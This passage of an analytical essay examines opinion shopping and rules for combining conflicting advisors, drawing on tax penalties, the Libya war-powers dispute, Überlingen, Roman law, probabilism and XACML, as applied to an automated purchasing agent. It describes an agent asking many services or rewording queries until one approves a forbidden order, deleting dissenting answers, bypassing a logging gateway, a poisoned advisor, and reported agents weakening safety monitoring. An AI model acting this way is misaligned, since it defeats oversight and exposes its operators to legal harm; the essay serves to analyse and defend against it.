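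The IRS's *Temporary rules under section 6662A and sections 6662 and 6664, as amended* (2005) let a promoter recommend an independent advisor, unless the two have an understanding that the advisor will give favourable opinions to the people the promoter sends. Under the rules, an advisor also has a conflict of interest if the fee is to be refunded when the tax benefits fail. A refund for wrong advice should make an advisor more careful, but if it is due only when the tax authority catches the error, the advisor also gains from keeping the transaction hidden. A retailer that wants refunds from its lookup service should therefore base them on its own rechecks.

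In 2010 Congress removed the defence for transactions without economic substance, so even an honest opinion from an independent lawyer no longer prevents a penalty in those cases.

None of these rules depends on how many advisors the taxpayer asked. A taxpayer could consult ten independent lawyers, pay each by the hour and keep only the one favourable letter, and section 6664 would not disqualify the lawyer who wrote it. The taxpayer ought to fail the good-faith requirement, since nobody sincerely relies on one lawyer after nine others have said no. But the IRS would have to learn about the other nine, and the taxpayer has no reason to mention them.

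### The president's lawyers and the war in Libya

People also shop for opinions when nobody is selling anything. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a US president to withdraw forces from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress has approved their use. In spring 2011, American forces were bombing Libya without that approval as the 60-day deadline approached.

Presidents normally get their authoritative reading of the law from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), a small office in the Justice Department. They can overrule it, but rarely do. Goldsmith's *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011) reports that the acting head of the OLC, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, advised President Obama that the US operation in Libya amounted to hostilities, which would have required him to stop it or scale it back. Obama instead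 adopted the contrary view of Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, and continued the operation. JURIST's *Obama administration lawyers divided over legality of US operations in Libya* (2011) describes the same split. Both accounts rely on Charlie Savage's reporting in the *New York Times*, so they count as one source.

Koh told the Senate that the statute does not define "hostilities" and that the American role was limited, with little danger to US troops and little risk of escalation. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mocked this as the view that hitting someone isn't hostile if they can't hit back, and accused the White House of having "forum-shopped". The law blog Balkinization (2011) called it unusual to overrule the head of the OLC.

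The White House answered that lawyers would naturally disagree about applying a statute nearly 40 years old to a new kind of conflict. Its defenders could add that the president, not the OLC, has the final word within the executive branch. *Libya and “Hostilities”* (2011), a reply in *Harvard Law Review Forum* to one of the critics, Bruce Ackerman, points out that he defended the OLC after devoting much of a book to attacking the system of legal interpretation to which it belongs. That may be inconsistent, but it doesn't settle whether the White House handled the question properly.

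The order of events is more damaging because, on Savage's later account, the president already knew what he wanted to do when a legal reading that allowed it prevailed. Lawfare's *More on the Decline of OLC* draws on that account, in which Johnson circulated a paper arguing that the operation would comply if US forces stopped bombing and only supported their allies. Krass largely agreed, and Koh's own office put out a memo with a similar conclusion. This looked like the lawyers' consensus, but Obama then decided not to scale back.

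There was also little record of the unfavourable advice. The OLC never circulated a memo. emptywheel's *The Charlie-Savage-Used-to-Be-Richard-Lugar’s-Intern SFRC Libya Hearing* recounts that a Senate committee invited the overruled lawyers to a hearing, but they declined and Koh appeared alone. The senators could question Koh, who had advised that the action was permitted, but they knew mainly from a newspaper that the other lawyers had advised it was forbidden.

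### What hidden queries do to an approval

An approval picked from many answers can be weak evidence even if every advisor was honest. If each advisor wrongly approves one forbidden order in ten, and their errors are independent, the chance that ten advisors all refuse a forbidden order is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An agent that asks all ten therefore has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approval.

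Suppose each advisor approves nine in ten allowed orders and one in ten forbidden ones, and that the order is initially equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If the agent asks only one advisor and gets a "permitted", the probability that the order is allowed rises to 0.90. If the agent asks ten advisors and shows the retailer a single approval, the retailer learns only that at least one of the ten approved. That is almost certain for an allowed order and 65% likely for a forbidden one, so the odds that the order is allowed rise only to about 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.61.

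| Queries behind the one approval shown | Chance that a forbidden order gets at least one approval | Probability that the order is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.53 |

The retailer can make this correction only if it knows how many times the agent asked. If it assumes one query when there were ten, it will put the probability that the order is allowed at 0.90 instead of 0.61. It would learn more from seeing all the answers. One approval and nine refusals from independent advisors would put the odds against the order being allowed at about 43 million to 1.

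Real advisors are rarely this independent. If all ten copy the same database, a forbidden order still has only a 10% chance of getting an approval, no matter how many of them the agent asks. Shopping therefore works best when the advisors' errors are unrelated, which is also when a second opinion is worth having.

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp described the same effect in a 2009 model of credit ratings, the grades that agencies give to bonds and similar assets. In their model the agencies are honest, but each rating contains some random error. The issuer sees several ratings and can choose to publish only the best, and investors don't account for this selection. The agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so the issuer gains little by choosing, but their ratings of complex assets vary more, and the best one can be far too high.

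For example, suppose three agencies estimate the value of an asset worth 100. The highest estimate will average about 100.8 if their errors are typically about 1 point, and about 108.5 if their errors are typically 10 points, even though no agency is less honest in the second case.

Legal questions differ in the same way. Every competent service will agree on whether a supplier has a VAT number, but services are much more likely to disagree on whether a judgment under appeal is "final and binding". An agent could ask several services about the judgment and pick the answer it wants.

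### Why agents make shopping easy

Getting opinions from ten tax lawyers would have been slow and very expensive, but ten queries to an automated service might take a few seconds and cost pennies. If ten of the purchasing agent's 25 doubtful orders one night are forbidden, and it asks once about each order, it lets through one forbidden order on average. If it instead asks up to ten independent services about each order and stops at the first "permitted", it lets through six or seven.

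An agent can shop for a favorable answer without anyone intending it to. Programmers routinely have software retry failed requests, because the network may have dropped them. An agent that treats the answer "forbidden" as a failed request will ask again. Training can have the same effect if it rewards completed orders and ignores how many times the agent asked.

An agent can shop for answers with only one advisor. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, as reporters found with New York's business chatbot. Repeating a question helps the agent only if the model's errors vary between attempts. Suppose a model wrongly approves 10% of forbidden orders. If these are always the same orders, asking again changes nothing. But if every forbidden order has a 10% chance of approval each time, an agent that asks ten times has about a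 65% chance of getting at least one approval. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so anyone testing a lookup service should ask it each question several times.

Rewording is harder to detect. The agent could ask about "a supplier that a court has found liable for unpaid tax" and, if the service refuses, ask again about "a supplier with no final tax judgment against it". Both descriptions are true while the supplier's appeal is pending, but the second is more likely to be approved. An agent that tries twenty such descriptions is searching for one that leads the service to make a mistake.

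Some agents might not ask again. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Remedies for opinion shopping

If the retailer names the advisor before the agent asks anything, and the agent asks only once, a "permitted" answer again has a 0.90 chance of being right. The agent's instructions can name one service and one replacement for when it is offline. They should also set the wording of the question, because an agent with a single advisor can still reword it. A form with required fields for the supplier's registration number, any judgments and the state of any appeal leaves less room for rewording than free text. Purchasing managers could still choose a lenient service by trying five on last year's orders and signing up with the one that approved the most. Someone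 outside purchasing should run that trial instead and compare how often each service approved forbidden orders.

A log of every query lets other people check how many answers the agent got before it got an approval. The log can include the details the retailer would save to prove it relied on an official answer, plus the version of the service. The agent should not keep this log itself, since it could leave things out. Instead, the retailer can route all queries through a gateway, a program that passes messages between the agent and the services and records them where the agent can't delete them. The agent could still bypass the gateway by asking a general chatbot, so the retailer also has to restrict which outside services the agent can reach.

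Companies may not want such a log, because nine recorded refusals would look terrible in court. KPMG used sham claims of lawyer–client confidentiality to hide its shelters from the IRS. A regulator could remove any advantage of keeping no records by treating an approval without a complete log as one picked from many. Similarly, under the 2004 tax law, taxpayers who don't properly report the transaction lose the good-faith defence, and their penalty rises from 20% to 30%.

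Lookup services could also report their refusals to the retailer's compliance department. This would take little effort and would quickly expose an agent that collects "forbidden" answers and orders anyway. A register of refusals shared between services would catch an agent that goes from one service to the next, but it would have greater drawbacks. If one service wrongly refused an order and the others deferred to the register, they would all refuse it, much as every bank refused the same customers because of one database. Competitors could also use the register to see what the retailer was planning to buy. Later advisors should therefore answer without seeing earlier refusals, and whoever makes the decision should see all the answers.

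### An honest second opinion

An agent can query a second service without shopping for the answer it wants, just as a patient can ask another surgeon after a frightening diagnosis. The distinction depends on whether the second advisor gets the same facts and whether the first answer still counts.

Asking again only after a refusal can be a sensible policy. If the agent asks a second, independent service whenever the first answers "forbidden", and follows the second answer, then with the error rates used above, the share of forbidden orders it approves rises from 10% to 19%, while the share of allowed orders it refuses falls from 10% to 1%. The retailer might accept that for cheap orders where a mistake does little harm. The policy becomes dishonest if the agent presents the second service's "permitted" as though it had asked nobody else, because the order then appears to have a 0.90 probability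 of being allowed when the probability is at most 0.84.

The retailer can have the agent ask two services about every expensive order, say above £50,000, whatever the first one answers. The agent then can't use the second query just to escape a refusal. The services will sometimes disagree. If they are equally reliable, their answers cancel out, leaving the odds that the order is permitted unchanged, so the retailer has to decide in advance what the agent should do in that case.

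## Fixed rules for disagreeing authorities: pilots, Roman jurists, confessors and access-control software

A combining rule is a procedure, fixed in advance, that turns several advisories into one decision. Airline pilots have a strict combining rule for when their controller and their instruments disagree. The rule took its present form after a collision in which one crew received opposite orders within seven seconds.

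### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, two aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One was a Tupolev taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. The other was a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots, flying from Bergamo to Brussels. A single controller in Zurich was directing both.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. If it predicts a collision, a synthetic voice orders the pilots to climb or descend. The two aircraft's computers coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

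| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS orders a climb. The Boeing's TCAS orders a descent, and the Boeing crew obeys. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS is ordering a climb. The instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
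| 29 | The controller, who has had no reply, repeats the order to descend. The Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS orders a faster descent. |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not notice the message. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS orders a faster climb, and the copilot points this out too. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people on board died.

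The controller's order would have kept the aircraft safely apart if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. But the Boeing was descending too, and the controller didn't know this because TCAS had no automatic link to the ground. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but technicians had switched off the main phone system there and the backup was faulty.

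TCAS can reverse its orders if a crew does the opposite of what it ordered. It does so only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust it. The two aircraft were less than 100 feet apart and descending at nearly the same rate, so TCAS did not reverse its orders.

### Contradictory manuals

The Tupolev crew had no clear rule about whether a controller's order or a TCAS order took priority. Their flight manual listed obeying controllers among the most important means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as "an additional instrument", yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. Similarly, the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but required pilots to follow it when the two conflicted.

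The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, also gave inconsistent guidance. Under training objectives it circulated in 1997, pilots with conflicting orders should follow TCAS, but its operating procedures left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority". BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction, the Tupolev crew's decision and the night staffing in Zurich.

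Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in the same way in January 2001, when a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS order and one crew manoeuvred against TCAS. About 100 people were hurt. Japanese investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

In August 2002, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* asked governments to make sure that pilots follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even when a controller tells them otherwise. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) announced clearer operating procedures. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also binds the controller, who must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Pilots may disobey TCAS only if obeying would endanger the aircraft.

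The ranking has more than two levels. Under ICAO's amended procedures, alarms for a stall, wind shear or nearby ground outrank TCAS. Pilots may not manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. *ACAS Bulletin 22* notes that they must follow the controller's instructions until TCAS issues an actual order.

### Why a fixed order suits pilots

TCAS issues its orders 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest and is designed for pilots to react within five seconds, so they have no time to weigh evidence. Its information also tends to be better than a controller's, because the controller's radar updates more slowly, as FlightGlobal explains. Pilots who think they can see the threat may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

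I think the need to coordinate is the more important reason. Suppose each crew uses its own judgement and follows TCAS 90% of the time, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one crew disobeys is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, and in those cases both aircraft climb or both descend. If both crews always obey, this never happens. Even a crew with excellent judgement can cause a collision by using it, because the other crew can't know what it will decide. Disobedience also limits the orders the other aircraft's TCAS can give. ICAO warns that this leaves the other aircraft less protected than if the disobedient one had carried no TCAS.

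A rule that put the controller first would not have prevented the collision over Überlingen. The controller had instructed only one crew, so the Boeing's pilots would still have obeyed TCAS and descended.

Some crews still break the rule. In 2015 EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, reviewed 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close. Seven were in the most severe category, and in two of those a crew had not followed TCAS. Learmount describes a Boeing 767 that climbed on a controller's instruction although its TCAS had ordered a descent. An Airbus was climbing as its own TCAS had ordered, and the two aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically. More than ten years after Überlingen, *ACAS II*, a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), warned that crews could still read some manuals as allowing them to ignore TCAS if they could see the other aircraft.

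A fixed ranking also means that people follow the top-ranked advisor when it is wrong. TCAS gets the other aircraft's altitude from that aircraft's transponder, so a false altitude could produce a wrong instruction, which the crew would normally have to follow.

The purchasing agent has hours rather than seconds to decide, and most of its orders don't depend on another agent making a matching choice. Its case is closer to the pilots' when it and a supplier's agent must apply the same country's law to a contract, because using the same rule then matters more than using the best one.

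### Counting Roman jurists

Roman judges had more time than pilots but far too much advice. Much of Roman law consisted of the writings of jurists, legal experts whose opinions carried authority in court, and these writings filled hundreds of volumes and often disagreed. In 426 the government of the emperor Valentinian III, who was seven years old, issued the Law of Citations. It gave judges a procedure:

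1. Count the opinions of five jurists, Papinian, Paul, Gaius, Ulpian and Modestinus, and of earlier jurists whom they quote.
2. Follow the majority.
3. If the numbers are equal, follow Papinian.
4. If Papinian wrote nothing on the point, use your own judgement.

All five jurists had been dead for more than 150 years, so no one could bribe them. The list was also closed, so a rich litigant couldn't hire a sixth expert.

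The choice of names was odd, though. The law's opening, which Bassano's *Commentaire* gives in French, expressly raised Gaius to the same authority as Paul and Ulpian. Pugsley (2017), in *From the Law of Citations to Justinian's Digest*, considers neither Gaius nor Modestinus their equal, yet Julian, the greatest jurist of his age, counted only because others had quoted him. Pugsley suspects that the list began with Papinian and everyone he quoted, and that somebody later added the other four because Papinian never quoted them. If so, the choice of names depended partly on who had cited whom, and not just on the jurists' quality.

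The procedure could also give different results for the same opinions, depending on where they were written. The law excluded the notes that Paul and Ulpian had written on Papinian's works. If both disagreed with Papinian and nobody else had written on the point, Papinian lost by two votes to one when they had disagreed in their own books, but won when they had done so only in their notes. A retailer could make a similar mistake by counting a service's verdicts but ignoring the warnings attached to them.

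The jurists' votes were not always independent either. Modestinus had been Ulpian's pupil, and if he was only repeating his teacher's view, his vote was no further evidence that the view was right.

As some protection against false texts, the law let a judge use a quoted jurist only after someone had compared manuscripts. Pugsley thinks this meant checking the quotation against the original book, while others think it meant comparing several copies of that book. Watson, in *The Law of Citations and Classical Texts in the Post-Classical Period*, notes that the law did not require this for the five main jurists. A forger would therefore have done best to alter a copy of Papinian, whose view broke ties and needed no check.

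Pugsley also describes a slower effect. Once law was "simple arithmetic", a passage in which Paul had been outvoted was useless in court, so there was no point in copying it, and arguments that might have persuaded a later generation could disappear. Similarly, when an agent stores only the final "permitted" and deletes the dissenting answer, nobody can properly reconsider the decision if the dissenter turns out to be right.

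The historian Edward Gibbon asked whether a judge had to follow Papinian or the majority against the judge's own conscience. He answered, in a footnote in the edition hosted by the online library CCEL, that a legislator could give even a false opinion "the validity, not of truth, but of law", so a source can be authoritative without being accurate. He compared the problem to the disputes of the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, who had argued about it for more than a century.

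### Confessors and "probable" opinions

Catholic priests who heard confessions had to tell people whether acts were sinful, and the theologians they consulted often disagreed. Theologians called an opinion "probable" if serious arguments or respected authorities supported it. It didn't have to be more likely true than false, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable.

Suppose a merchant wants to sign a contract that may count as usury. Four respected theologians forbid it and one, equally respected, allows it. There were three main answers to what the merchant may do:

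- Under probabilism, the merchant may sign, because one solid opinion in favour is enough even if the opposite is more probable. The Spanish theologian Bartolomé de Medina first formulated this view in 1577.
- Under probabiliorism, the merchant may sign only if the permissive opinion is the more probable one.
- Under tutiorism, the merchant must take the safer course, the one that can't be a sin, and not sign.

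The defenders of probabilism argued that a doubtful law does not bind. A lawgiver has to make a duty known, and if serious experts can't agree that it exists, the lawgiver hasn't made it known well enough. A confessor who insisted on the stricter opinion would therefore be inventing a duty. The argument is respectable, and courts often reason similarly when they read an unclear criminal statute in favour of the accused.

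Probabilists accepted that their rule has limits. A hunter who is unsure whether a deer or a person is moving in the bushes must not shoot just because it is probably a deer. His doubt is about a fact, and a mistake would kill someone whatever the law is. The purchasing agent has a doubt about the law when it is unsure whether a judgment under appeal counts, and a doubt about a fact when it is unsure whether the supplier has since paid.

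Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in the *Provincial Letters* (1656–57). In the fifth letter, a fictional Jesuit explains that a single serious theologian can make an opinion probable. He adds that a theologian may give advice contrary to their own view if it suits the person asking better. A confessor must absolve anyone who follows a probable opinion, even if the confessor thinks it wrong. The narrator replies that probability is not enough and that one should look for certainty.

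Pascal was writing satire on behalf of the Jesuits' opponents and picked the most embarrassing passages, but the problem he described was real. If one favourable authority is enough, opinion shopping becomes legitimate unless somebody controls which authorities count.

The popes condemned the extremes on both sides, but not ordinary probabilism or probabiliorism. In 1665 Alexander VII rejected the claim that a recent author's opinion counts as probable until Rome has ruled against it. In 1679 Innocent XI rejected the claim that even a slight probability is enough to act on, and the view that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion. A judge's mistake harms someone else, so it is harder to justify by appeal to the judge's own freedom. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the strictest form of tutiorism, which forbids following even the most probable opinion unless it is certain.

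In the eighteenth century Alphonsus Liguori, an Italian bishop, defended a compromise for cases where opposing opinions were about equally strong. A person could act freely if the doubt was whether a law had ever existed, but had to keep obeying an existing law if the doubt was whether it had ended. Under this rule a retailer could place an order if it was unsure whether any ban covered its supplier, but not if it knew of a ban and was unsure whether an appeal had lifted it.

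### XACML's combining rules

Programmers face the same kind of conflict when several policies govern one computer file. The industry body OASIS first published XACML, a standard language for writing such policies, in 2003. Suppose a nurse tries to open the record of a patient who is also the nurse's brother. One hospital policy lets ward staff read their patients' records, but another forbids staff to read the records of relatives. A program evaluates each policy and gets "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or, if an error or a missing fact prevents an answer, "indeterminate".

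The administrator chooses in advance how the program combines these results:

- Deny-overrides refuses access if any policy returns "deny".
- Permit-overrides grants access if any policy returns "permit".
- First-applicable goes through the policies in a listed order and uses the first "permit" or "deny" it reaches.

Deny-overrides would keep the nurse out, which is probably what the hospital wants. Permit-overrides is useful in emergencies, when a doctor must be able to open a record despite the usual restrictions. First-applicable is convenient for exceptions, which the administrator lists above the general policy, but accidentally reordering the list can change the result. The standard also has only-one-applicable, which produces an error if more than one policy covers the case.

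XACML handles missing answers more carefully than the Roman law did. In version 3.0, if one policy returns "permit" and another that could have returned "deny" breaks down, the deny-overrides rule yields "indeterminate" instead of "permit". A cautious program then denies access. If it ignored services that were offline, an attacker could get approval just by disabling the strictest one.

### The same three answers under every rule

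Suppose the purchasing agent asks services A, B and C about an order. A and B answer "permitted" and C answers "forbidden".

| Rule | Decision |
|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, as in the cockpit | Permitted if A or B ranks highest, forbidden if C does |
| Majority with a tie-breaker, as in the Law of Citations | Permitted, by two to one |
| Probabilism | Permitted, if A or B is a respectable authority |
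| Probabiliorism | Permitted, if the three are equally reliable |
| Tutiorism | Forbidden |
| Deny-overrides | Forbidden |
| Permit-overrides | Permitted |
| First-applicable, in the order A, B, C | Permitted |
| Only-one-applicable | No decision |

Tutiorism and deny-overrides amount to the same rule here. Probabilism is permit-overrides that counts only advisors who meet a minimum standard. Probabiliorism is the only rule in the table that depends on how good each advisor is. If all three advisors approve 90% of allowed orders and 10% of forbidden ones, C's refusal cancels one of the two approvals, and even odds become 9 to 1 that the order is allowed. But if C refuses only 1% of allowed orders and 90% of forbidden ones, its refusal multiplies the odds that the order is forbidden by 90. The approvals from A and B multiply the odds that it is allowed by only 81, so the order is slightly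 more likely to be forbidden.

The retailer has to choose the rule before the agent asks. An agent that could pick its rule after seeing the answers could get whichever result it liked, just as someone can shop among advisors for a favorable opinion.

### What one poisoned advisor can do

Suppose an attacker controls one of the three services. The other two are uncompromised and independent, with the same 10% error rates as before. The attacker makes the controlled service always answer "permitted" to get a forbidden order through, or always answer "forbidden" to block an allowed one.

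| Rule | Forbidden orders approved: all honest | Forbidden orders approved: one always answers "permitted" | Allowed orders refused: all honest | Allowed orders refused: one always answers "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | 0.1% | 1% | 27% | 100% |
| Permit-overrides | 27% | 100% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 19% | 2.8% | 19% |
| First-applicable, poisoned service first | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
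| First-applicable, poisoned service lower down | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under deny-overrides, the attacker can block everything but can get almost nothing approved. That is worthwhile if a forbidden order would be a disaster, but the rule blocks 27% of allowed orders even when all three services are honest. A bank that turns away everyone with a World-Check entry is using deny-overrides, so anyone who can create an entry can veto the bank's customers.

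Permit-overrides has the opposite weakness, which is harder to notice. If a poisoned service approved every order, business would continue as usual until a regulator contacted the company. If it blocked every order, the warehouse would run empty and somebody would investigate within days. A careful attacker would be more selective, though, and blocking only one competitor's orders would attract little attention under any rule.

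Probabilism shares this weakness and relies entirely on its test for who counts as a respectable authority. An attacker needs to get only one false authority past that test. The claim that Alexander VII condemned would have made this easy, since it admitted every new author until somebody objected. A marketplace that lists any lookup service until somebody reports it has the same flaw.

Under a majority vote, the attacker needs one other service to approve a forbidden order, and an honest service may do so by mistake. The poisoned service therefore still gets 19% of forbidden orders approved. The attacker could succeed more often by waiting for questions that honest services often get wrong, such as whether a judgment under appeal is final. Using five services would reduce the 19% to about 5%, provided the other four were honest and independent.

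If anyone can add a service to the vote, a bad service may easily gain real accomplices, because one person can run several services under different names. A closed list like the Romans' prevents this, so the retailer should decide which services vote. Weighting services by their past errors could reduce a bad service's influence, but only after someone had caught its mistakes.

The tie-breaker needs more protection than the other voters. Suppose an attacker controls the service in Papinian's position, and the two honest services outvote it by refusing a forbidden order. If the attacker can knock one honest service offline, the vote is tied and the attacker's service decides. Counting a missing answer as "unclear" and escalating the case to an employee prevents this, though the attacker can then delay orders by keeping a service offline.

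With first-applicable and a fixed ranking, the outcome depends on the top-ranked service. A poisoned service lower down has no effect as long as the ones above it answer. This suits a retailer that has one service it can protect well, but it also helps an attacker who can get at that service. If the agent moves down the list whenever a service is offline, disabling the top one can help an attacker as much as poisoning it.

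An attacker may only need to change the rule for settling disagreements, without poisoning any service. Changing deny-overrides to permit-overrides takes one line in a settings file, and moving a service to the top of a list is an even smaller edit. The agent should not be able to edit these settings, especially if its training rewards completed orders.

XACML lets administrators put groups of policies inside other groups, each with its own combining rule. A retailer could copy this by taking a vote of its private services, then using deny-overrides to combine the result with the government's sanctions list. One poisoned private service would usually be outvoted, and even three could not approve an order that the sanctions list forbids. Three could still block an allowed order, so somebody should review a sample of the refusals.

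## Weighing conflicting advisories: the purchasing agent's decision worked through

Most fixed combining rules treat all advisors alike, but the purchasing agent may know that some of its advisors are better than others. Suppose it asks three services about tonight's order from the supplier that lost its tax case. A state service answers "forbidden" and two commercial services answer "permitted". The retailer has tested all three on old cases:

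- The state service is right nine times in ten, about allowed and forbidden orders alike.
- Each commercial service approves 90% of allowed orders, but also 60% of forbidden ones.

A majority vote would place the order. To weigh the answers instead, the agent starts from even odds and multiplies them by each answer's likelihood ratio. The state service answers "forbidden" to 10% of allowed orders and 90% of forbidden ones, so its answer multiplies the odds that the order is allowed by 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9. Each commercial approval multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If the two commercial services err independently, the odds become

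1 × 1/9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.25

which is a probability of 0.20. If both services run on the same model and always give the same answer, the agent should count their approval only once. The odds are then 1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6, a probability of about 0.14.

So the order is probably forbidden, even though two of the three advisors approve it. The order would need six independent commercial approvals to be more likely allowed than forbidden. The calculation also assumes that the agent counts every answer it received, including unwelcome ones.

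The majority vote would approve about 41% of forbidden orders if the commercial services were independent, compared with 10% if the agent followed the state service alone. If the commercial services ran on the same model, they would outvote the state service whenever they disagreed with it, and the vote would approve 60% of forbidden orders. The vote's one advantage is that it would refuse fewer allowed orders, 3% with independent services compared with 10% for the state service alone.

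### Condorcet's theorem and models that fail together

The case for majority votes goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently and that each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and adding voters brings the majority's chance of being right closer to certainty.

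If three advisors are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³ = 51.2%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With three identical advisors, the majority is right only 80% of the time, because they are always right or wrong together.

The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority worse. The commercial services judge only 40% of forbidden orders correctly. Even if the services were independent, a majority of three would judge about 35% of these orders correctly, and a majority of eleven about 25%.

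Language models' errors are far from independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. That comparison slightly favors the single model, since nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models were independent and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions.

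Buying from different companies may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so using better models won't necessarily make a panel more independent.

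In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3. If n equally good forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging them is worth about as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. For the three models, this is 3 ÷ 2.54, or about 1.2. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, but the retailer would clearly be paying for three opinions and getting little more than one. It would do better to combine different kinds of advisor, such as a court register, a language model and a lawyer.

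### Adding the stakes

Even a good probability doesn't tell the agent what to do until it knows what a mistake would cost. Suppose the order earns the retailer £10,000 if it is allowed and loses £100,000 if it is forbidden, while refusing costs nothing. If p is the probability that the order is allowed, placing it pays on average when

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 100,000

which means that p must be above 100 ÷ 110, or about 0.91. At 0.20, placing the order would lose £78,000 on average.

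The agent can work out every combination of answers in advance:

| State service | Commercial services | Probability that the order is allowed, if they are independent | Probability, if they run on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Both permitted | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Permitted | One of each | 0.77 | Cannot happen |
| Permitted | Both forbidden | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Forbidden | Both permitted | 0.20 | 0.14 |
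| Forbidden | One of each | 0.04 | Cannot happen |
| Forbidden | Both forbidden | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Only unanimous approval takes the probability above 0.91, so with these stakes, weighing the advisories leads to the same decisions as letting any advisor veto the order. If the possible gain and loss were equal, the limit would be 0.5. In the third row, the two commercial services' refusals would then outweigh the state's approval only if the services were independent.

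If 19 in 20 such orders turn out to be allowed, the agent starts from odds of 19 to 1, and the same three answers as tonight's leave a 0.83 probability that the order is allowed, instead of 0.20. That is still too low for a £100,000 risk.

### When to escalate, wait or choose something else

The agent can also pass the decision to a person. Suppose this costs £500 in time and delay, and the person always finds the right answer. At a probability of 0.20, escalating is worth 0.2 × £10,000 − £500 = £1,500 on average, which beats refusing. Escalating beats refusing whenever p × £10,000 is more than £500, and it beats placing the order whenever (1 − p) × £100,000 is more than £500. The agent should escalate when p is between 0.05 and 0.995, which includes cases where all three services approve.

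By the same reasoning, the agent should decide for itself rather than escalate if the order is a hundred times smaller, because escalating would cost £500 to protect a gain of £100. It would still need a probability above 0.91 to place the order.

These figures overstate the person's accuracy. Suppose a lawyer approves 95% of allowed orders and 5% of forbidden ones. A "yes" from that lawyer would raise the probability that tonight's order is allowed from 0.20 to 0.83, which isn't enough to place the order, so there would be no point in asking. Escalation works better when the person can get information the services didn't have, for example by calling the court to ask whether it has suspended the judgment.

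If an answer will take a few days, the agent can take a reversible step to keep the purchase possible. It might pay £300 to reserve the goods, with a right to cancel, while the retailer waits for a written answer from the tax authority. A 20% chance of a £10,000 profit is worth £2,000, so the fee is reasonable. But the reservation must also be lawful. If the rule forbids any contract with the supplier, cancelling later won't undo the breach.

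The best choice is often an action that every advisor allows. If another supplier with no tax dispute can deliver the same goods for a profit of £8,000, the agent should buy from that supplier. The retailer gives up £2,000 of possible profit and avoids nearly all the risk.

Refusing tonight's order could also break a rule, because the retailer may have signed a contract to buy a minimum quantity each month. The agent should ask its advisors about refusing as well as ordering.

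### How a novice can judge experts

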